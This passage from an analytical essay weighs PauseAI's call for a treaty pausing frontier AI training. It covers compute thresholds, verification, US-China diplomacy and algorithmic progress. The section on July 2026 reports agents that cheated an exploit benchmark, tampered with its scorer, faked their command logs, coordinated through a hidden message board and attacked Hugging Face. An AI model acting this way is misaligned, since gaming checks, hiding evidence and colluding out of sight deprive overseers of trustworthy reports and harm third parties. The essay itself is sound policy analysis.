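| Limits on connections | Chips exchange too little data to train a large model together | Under a year | New training methods need much less data exchange |
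| Sealed supervisor processor | A tamper-proof unit checks everything the chip does and enforces a FLOP limit | Several years of research | Nobody can deploy it yet |

The second mechanism relies on slow cables, which would permit inference but prevent training. Scher and colleagues explain that training with the methods of 2025 required chips to exchange data much faster than inference did. But Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that limits on connections will remain useful for long, because researchers at DeepMind have trained models with about a hundredth of the usual connection speed and got comparable results. They also warn that someone could divide a large run into smaller ones to stay under a limit on individual chips, so inspectors would need to link records from many places.

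Until better hardware exists, people have to do much of the checking. Scher and colleagues want inspectors on site, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. They also want some of the work that operators declare to be rerun to see whether the results match. If these checks still leave doubt, their draft requires the operator to switch the chips off. Such a treaty could therefore interrupt services that PauseAI Global promises to leave legal, because nobody could prove that the chips were running an old model.

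PauseAI Global's exemption for narrow AI makes its demand more attractive to voters but also harder to verify, because inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a model is general or narrow. The same chips can train a chatbot or a system that reads medical scans, and both runs use electricity in the same way. To apply the exemption, an inspector would have to examine the training data and code, which are often a company's most valuable secrets.

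In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposed treaty, Scher acknowledged that it is difficult to distinguish harmless AI activity from dangerous activity. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is using an existing one dangerously. That supports PauseAI's focus on training, as long as existing models cannot themselves do much to advance AI research. In August 2025, the researchers thought it was not obvious that these models could.

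### What a full treaty would involve

The draft by Scher and colleagues shows how much oversight a verifiable pause might need. Developers could train models below 10^22 FLOP freely. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would have to submit all their code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of PauseAI Global's limit, would be illegal.

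The draft would also let a company keep training a model it already has, up to 10^23 FLOP. PauseAI Global does not say whether this would be allowed. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Under the draft, people could keep using all of them.

Under the draft, the treaty's technical body would decide on exceptions for narrow uses. It could authorise projects such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above the limit, unless the United States or China vetoed them. This is more workable than PauseAI Global's single sentence about cancer diagnosis because it gives a specific body responsibility for deciding which uses qualify. A medical company with a very large model would still have to ask for an exemption.

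Owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in declared facilities. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster that size would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, even on faster assumptions than those in the table above. It would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Few hobbyists own $500,000 worth of chips, so the rule would mainly affect businesses and institutions. The researchers admit that small clusters will be hard to find. They expect governments to use sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with technicians. These methods work only if a government honestly investigates its own companies.

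Scher and colleagues' most controversial proposal would restrict research. It would ban some work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips, and require supervision of the rest. They dislike the idea but think it necessary, because better methods would let people build dangerous models with fewer chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

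The draft would require much more than inspectors counting chips in a few enormous buildings. Scher and colleagues think it would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but that there was no political will to adopt it. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't assume the political will exists either. They are encouraged by earlier treaties, noting that 191 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that IAEA inspectors uncovered undeclared facilities in Iran, but they concede that the treaty failed to stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons. A frontier pause might have less room for failure if, as Scher and colleagues believe, one superintelligent system built anywhere could threaten everyone.

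### Would the United States and China join?

The most common political objection is that one of the two leading countries would refuse. PauseAI Global replies that it is asking for a treaty that binds both. In its *FAQ*, PauseAI argues that China should want such a treaty if it guarantees that other countries will stop too. It notes that China has strict AI rules, that the Chinese government has much to fear from an uncontrollable technology, and that China was the only country to mention a possible pause at a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI safety.

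These points suggest that China might negotiate, but they don't show that it would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres. Strict rules on chatbots help a government control its citizens, whereas a treaty would limit the government itself. The technical work doesn't settle the question either, since Koopmanschap and Barten say they did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

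PauseAI Global has also given mixed messages about what a country should do in the meantime. In October 2024, it wrote that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", and singled out the United States and California. In the next paragraph, it wrote that nobody can expect countries or companies to pause for long while their competitors continue. In *Building the Pause Button*, PauseAI says it does not expect any single country to be able to implement a pause.

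A reader raised this tension with Elmore in an online discussion. She replied that everyone has a moral duty to stop advancing dangerous capabilities, whatever others do, but that ideally everyone would stop together. Speaking for herself and not for PauseAI US, she added that a pause by one country would still make the world safer than no pause. If American companies stopped, she said, foreign developers would progress more slowly because they would have no new American research to imitate.

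Scher and colleagues are less hopeful. They estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, and that under an agreement between only the two countries, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. Their estimate doesn't conflict with Elmore's claim, because a Chinese company that caught up would then have to advance the frontier without an American leader to follow, and nobody knows how much that would slow it down.

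Other supporters of a slowdown doubt that one country can achieve it. The blogger josefely wrote *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026) for friends who want slower AI because of worries such as job losses, and the post sets out why a unilateral slowdown doesn't work. PauseAI Global's two statements are compatible if a national pause is a first step towards a treaty. But a politician who heard only "right now" could reasonably conclude that the movement wants the United States to stop alone.

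### Where diplomacy stands

By late 2026, the American and Chinese governments were talking about superintelligence, but they had not agreed to limit training. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warned in March that rapid progress towards global rules might become possible only after a crisis. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing by the American think tank Brookings for a July dialogue, described the two countries as moving further apart.

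Trump and Xi nevertheless agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to a White House announcement reported by Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the two governments also agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

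After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 21 November 2026). A week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

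Scher and colleagues propose building up to their treaty in stages, starting with measures that increase confidence and transparency. A dialogue and an incident channel could serve this purpose. The next stages would be harder, because the two governments would have to tell each other where their chips are and let inspectors in to count them.

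## Does a line drawn at large training runs still catch the danger?

Even a treaty that every country obeyed would fail if dangerous systems could come from small training runs or from models that already exist. PauseAI Global chose its limits with GPT-4 in mind, and developers have since found several ways to make models more capable without a larger run. The organisation answers many of the resulting objections on its website, in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*

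### Limits that date from GPT-4

PauseAI Global introduced its limit of 10^25 FLOP as part of a definition of "more powerful than GPT-4", but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4 itself. By that estimate, the limit was too low to match its description and would have barred anyone from training a second GPT-4.

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above the limit and another 22 that might be. The largest, xAI's Grok-3, used about 46 times the permitted computation. The total must be well above 33 by now. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models above the same threshold pose a "systemic risk". In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and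 306 such models by the end of 2028.

The limit of 86 per cent on MMLU is no more selective. OpenAI reported 88.7 per cent for GPT-4o in May 2024, and later leading models have scored around 90 per cent or more. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported 88.5 per cent for its V3 model that December. V3 has 671 billion parameters and took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which put it under both of PauseAI Global's size limits, so it would have been covered only because of its MMLU score.

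Models already above these limits could stay in service, so the ban would protect their owners from competitors who wanted to train equal ones. PauseAI Global answers that an agency could approve particular runs, so that researchers can learn from larger systems whose safety they can assure. The proposal requires a guarantee of safety, which nobody has given even for existing models, so it would not be enough for a developer to argue that a copy of a familiar model is no more dangerous than the original.

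Critics of the European rule complain that it covers too much. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported revising the threshold and letting developers rebut the presumption of risk. Covering a harmless model by mistake would be far more serious under PauseAI Global's proposal, which would bar the developer from training it, than under the European rule, which adds obligations.

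Few narrow systems are large enough to have this problem. Epoch AI looked for audio, biology and game-playing models above 10^25 FLOP and found none, though it thinks the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 are probably over the limit. PauseAI Global says it deliberately left "narrow" and "general" undefined and relied on its three tests, because narrow models tend to be small and a very powerful one might acquire general abilities. Its example is a video model good enough to produce a film in which an AI plans a successful takeover. By that reasoning, a ban on the next Veo would be intentional, even though the proposal's note about cancer diagnosis seems to promise otherwise.

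Al Ramiah and colleagues, who designed the Compute Pause Button, accept that any fixed computation threshold will go out of date. They suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly. The panel would use broad tests of ability to see how much computation a given level of performance now takes, then add a large safety margin. It would mostly lower the threshold as training became more efficient, whereas France and Germany want to raise it.

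### More capability from the same model

When PauseAI began, developers made most of their progress by pre-training larger models to predict ever more text. Reinforcement learning after pre-training now adds a great deal. The model attempts problems, a program grades the attempts, and further training makes the successful approaches more likely. Companies use this method to produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Articles listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describe reasoning models as an advance as large as the Transformer on some benchmarks. They also explain that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later training of a smaller model.

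Reinforcement learning is still training, so inspectors could count it toward a new model's training total. But the proposal doesn't settle how to treat further training of existing models.

Inference is harder to fit into the proposal. A user can let a finished model work for longer, or have it produce many answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more inference. The second model would be under PauseAI Global's FLOP limit. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a developer could stay below a training threshold without hiding anything.

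Developers can also turn a finished model into an agent without another training run, by giving it tools, a lasting memory and software that lets it act repeatedly towards a goal. According to Ansari, the resulting capability lies in the surrounding software as much as in the model.

In an online discussion, Tan objected that PauseAI assumes stopping larger training runs will stop more advanced AI, even though gains increasingly come from inference. The objection is sound for existing models, but training matters more than Tan allows. Inference and agent software amplify what a model can already do, and reasoning models learn to use extra inference largely through reinforcement learning, a form of training. A training ban would stop one source of progress but not the others.

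Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that if dangerous amounts of inference need a large cluster, inspectors will already be watching the site. But a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a handful, so watching large clusters helps only if the danger requires an enormous amount of inference.

PauseAI Global replies that its capability test exists to catch small models made dangerous by better methods, and that it also supports a pause on "relevant algorithmic and runtime improvements". It concedes that such a pause would be harder to enforce because hardware is easier to trace than software. The capability test applies only to models that nobody has trained yet, so a company could still improve an existing model with longer inference and better agent software. Meindertsma had argued for stopping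 training because users can add capabilities to a finished model, and that reason counts equally against exempting existing models.

Governments could regulate inference directly. Ansari assessed twenty ways to do so and found that companies already sell or use the underlying technology for fifteen of them, but that none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Such rules might work inside one country, but the United States and China could not rely on them to check each other.

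### The same capability for less computation

Better algorithms and training data steadily reduce the computation needed for a given capability. In February 2026, Anson Ho estimated in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this requirement falls by a factor of about ten a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. Over three years, the requirement is divided by the cube of the yearly factor. The table applies this to a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today, using the previous section's assumptions about H100 chips.

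| Yearly factor | FLOP after three years | H100 chips for a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (low end of Ho's range) | 1.25 × 10^24 | about 1,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | about 360 |
| 10 (Ho's best guess) | 10^22 | about 10 |
| 20 | 1.25 × 10^21 | 1 or 2 |
| 50 (high end of Ho's range) | 8 × 10^19 | 1, for about two days |

The estimates differ this much because researchers measure different things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several between about 2.5× and 3.2× a year, including one based on the pre-training of 231 language models up to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages of training. It estimates 16× to 60× a year, depending on the method, and projects about 20× for the following year. Ho warns that all such figures rest on sparse data.

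The table describes roughly GPT-4's level of capability, which PauseAI Global does not consider an existential threat. The same arithmetic matters more for a system that is dangerous. Suppose such a system would take 10^28 FLOP to train today. If the computation needed fell by a factor of ten each year, it would drop below the 10^25 limit in three years. If it fell by a factor of three each year, that would take a little over six. Nobody can say how long a fixed limit would hold, because the amount of computation a dangerous system needs is unknown.

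This trend is the basis for PauseAI's forecast of superintelligence trained at home for a few thousand dollars, and for the limits it suggests on chips and published algorithms. PauseAI also predicts that groups other than states could not secretly train human-level AI until at least a decade after the largest companies can. A millionfold fall in cost, from a billion dollars to a thousand, would take six years at Ho's best guess and nearly thirteen at a factor of three a year. The prediction of a decade's delay therefore depends on the lower estimates, or on a pause that slows research as well as training.

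Some evidence suggests that a cap on computation would slow research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the Transformer's advantage over an older design grows with the size of the training run. Ho reports that the Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from companies scaling up a few good ideas, and a cap would stop that scaling. However, the experiments were tiny by frontier standards, and Ho notes that the conclusion extrapolates from them across five orders of magnitude.

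Ho thinks better data explains much of the rest, including distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a stronger one. A pause would prevent developers from training stronger models to distill from, but PauseAI Global would allow today's models to stay in use, so developers could keep training small models on their output. A commenter on *Is pausing AI possible?* guessed that a strictly enforced threshold would slow AI development by a factor of two to four, and thought it misleading to call this a pause.

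### When the pause ends

Nora Belrose warned that a pause could be followed by a sudden jump, an effect called hardware overhang. She assumed that the chip performance available for a given price doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, better chips would contribute a factor of only about 2.3 over a three-year pause. If research continued at its usual speed, better algorithms would contribute a factor of 1,000 over the same period at Ho's best guess, or 27 if they improved by a factor of three a year.

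Holly Elmore identified the same danger in September 2023. She called overhang the one major potential harm of a pause, and worried especially about algorithms because they are harder to regulate than hardware. She wrote that the next large run might unexpectedly produce an unaligned superintelligence, and that this conceivably made a pause too dangerous. She concluded that it did not, because a pause would also give researchers time to work on alignment and governments time to tighten control of chip production.

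One remedy she mentioned was a schedule of small, controlled increases in the computation allowed for training, which she credited to the researcher Jaime Sevilla under the name "moving bright line". Each new model would be only somewhat more powerful than the last, so evaluators could notice trouble before the next step. But a scheduled increase lets companies advance the frontier even if nobody has shown that the next model is safe, and PauseAI wants a halt until that has been shown. The limit would also rise over time, whereas Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Lowering it keeps capability down during the pause but makes the possible jump when the pause ends larger.

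PauseAI Global wants to avoid that choice by pausing relevant hardware improvements and lifting the ban only when people know how to build safe AI, even on better chips. That would be enough if everything went to plan. But a pause could also end because a government changes its mind or a treaty collapses, and the organisation warns that a poorly enforced compromise might be worse than no pause. In those cases, whoever resumed first could take advantage of the overhang.

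### What existing models did in July 2026

In its FAQ, PauseAI says that current models are not an existential threat. That answer is undated and responds to a question about GPT-4, but current models now include the systems that broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

OpenAI had been testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must hack a program to obtain a hidden string called a flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR, which evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research found when they investigated what happened between 7 and 13 July. One agent decided that it could not solve its task legitimately and set up a message board in a software cache that agents in separate sandboxes could reach. Within hours, the agents had worked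 out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them cheat on every exercise.

The agents then wrongly judged that an automatic scorer might fail them for obvious cheating. They tried to tamper with it, replaced target programs with weaker ones, and developed a way to fake the record of their commands. About 1,200 agents used the board. One found Hugging Face credentials and designed a malicious upload that made the site's servers share unrelated files. About 700 joined the attack, most commonly to learn how the scorer worked.

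An unreleased internal model did most of this, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. That supports Meindertsma's argument that tests before release come too late. If PauseAI's ban had been in force early enough, it would have prevented the training of both models, but a ban that began that July would have let OpenAI keep running them. The incident also shows how much agents can add without a new training run, since hundreds of copies shared discoveries and divided the work.

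The episode is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to get a good score, and the investigators found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI was able to deactivate the main model afterwards. Nothing in the episode suggests that these systems could have killed large numbers of people or kept control of their own hardware against a determined effort to stop them, so it does not refute the FAQ. But the models did pursue a goal by means their makers had not approved, hide evidence and cooperate on a large scale, and these habits would make a more capable system dangerous.

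The investigation was also limited to one week, although OpenAI has said that agents had used such boards since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* pointed out that the investigators could not question the main model and had relied heavily on GPT-5.6 to read the transcripts, even though a version of GPT-5.6 had taken part.

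A model that is still allowed could also contribute to an existential risk without posing one itself. Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes any system that can substantially help to build a directly harmful successor. Epoch AI found signs that AI was already helping with software at OpenAI. The share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex programming tool completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 per cent a year later. This is far from automated research, but if better agent software enables existing models to automate research, they could keep improving algorithms throughout a ban on training.

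### Other places to draw the line

A pause could instead begin when tests find a dangerous ability. In a 2023 debate, one advocate of this conditional pause proposed measuring whether a model can copy itself and survive without human help. Development would stop once a model completed, say, 80 per cent of the necessary steps with 80 per cent reliability, and would resume when the developer had shown that the risk would not arise. The advocate expected this approach to allow more time for safety research on powerful models and to win wider support, because companies would not have to give up anything they were already doing. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose that companies pause and notify one another whenever a model fails such tests. Under the Existential Risk Observatory's proposed treaty, described in *New AI safety treaty paper out*, government safety institutes would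 make the judgement.

This approach covers small models and, if evaluators keep testing, finished models with new agent software. It would exempt a large but harmless weather model. But the advocate conceded that an unconditional pause is easier to explain and harder to game, and Al Ramiah and colleagues object that tests cannot find dangers nobody has thought of. A model also has to exist before it can fail the test, and Barnett thinks it may then be impossible to prove to another country that nobody has kept a copy. The best openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary drive.

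OpenAI's safety policy already contained a promise of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported in July that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have reached the "critical" level at which the company had pledged to pause, but OpenAI had not confirmed it. Fortune's *OpenAI hits pause on training in Hugging Face aftermath* (2026) reports that in August the company announced a two-week pause of major training runs and disclosed that another unreleased model, Astra, had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. So the promise had some effect, but OpenAI decided for itself whether its models had reached that level and how long to pause. A treaty would need independent evaluators with access to each country's best models, which may be harder to negotiate than access to its data centres.

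Lowering the compute threshold is simpler. Moving the ban from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, as Scher and colleagues propose, would offset one year of progress at Ho's best guess, or about two years if progress is threefold a year. But the rule would then cover more harmless models and smaller sites, which inspectors struggle to find. Two other treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a higher threshold, banning training only above 10^27 FLOP and regulating it from 10^25. They also cap computing speed, at 10^19 FLOP per second in one and 10^20 in the other, equivalent to about 10,000 or 100,000 H100s at peak. A speed cap can restrict inference as well as training, and inspectors can check it by counting chips, but it doesn't stop a dangerous model from running on a small cluster.

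Restrictions on research would address the cause of the falling threshold and also reduce the overhang. Barnett thinks governments would need some of these restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. He would aim them at work on general capabilities, and suggests that inspectors track leading researchers and interview them regularly, since few people can advance the frontier. But researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and no state could easily prove that it had no secret programme. Interviews would also become far less useful once AI systems could do the research themselves. PauseAI Global supports such limits in principle, but they would extend its demand from a few companies' largest computations to what scientists may study and publish.
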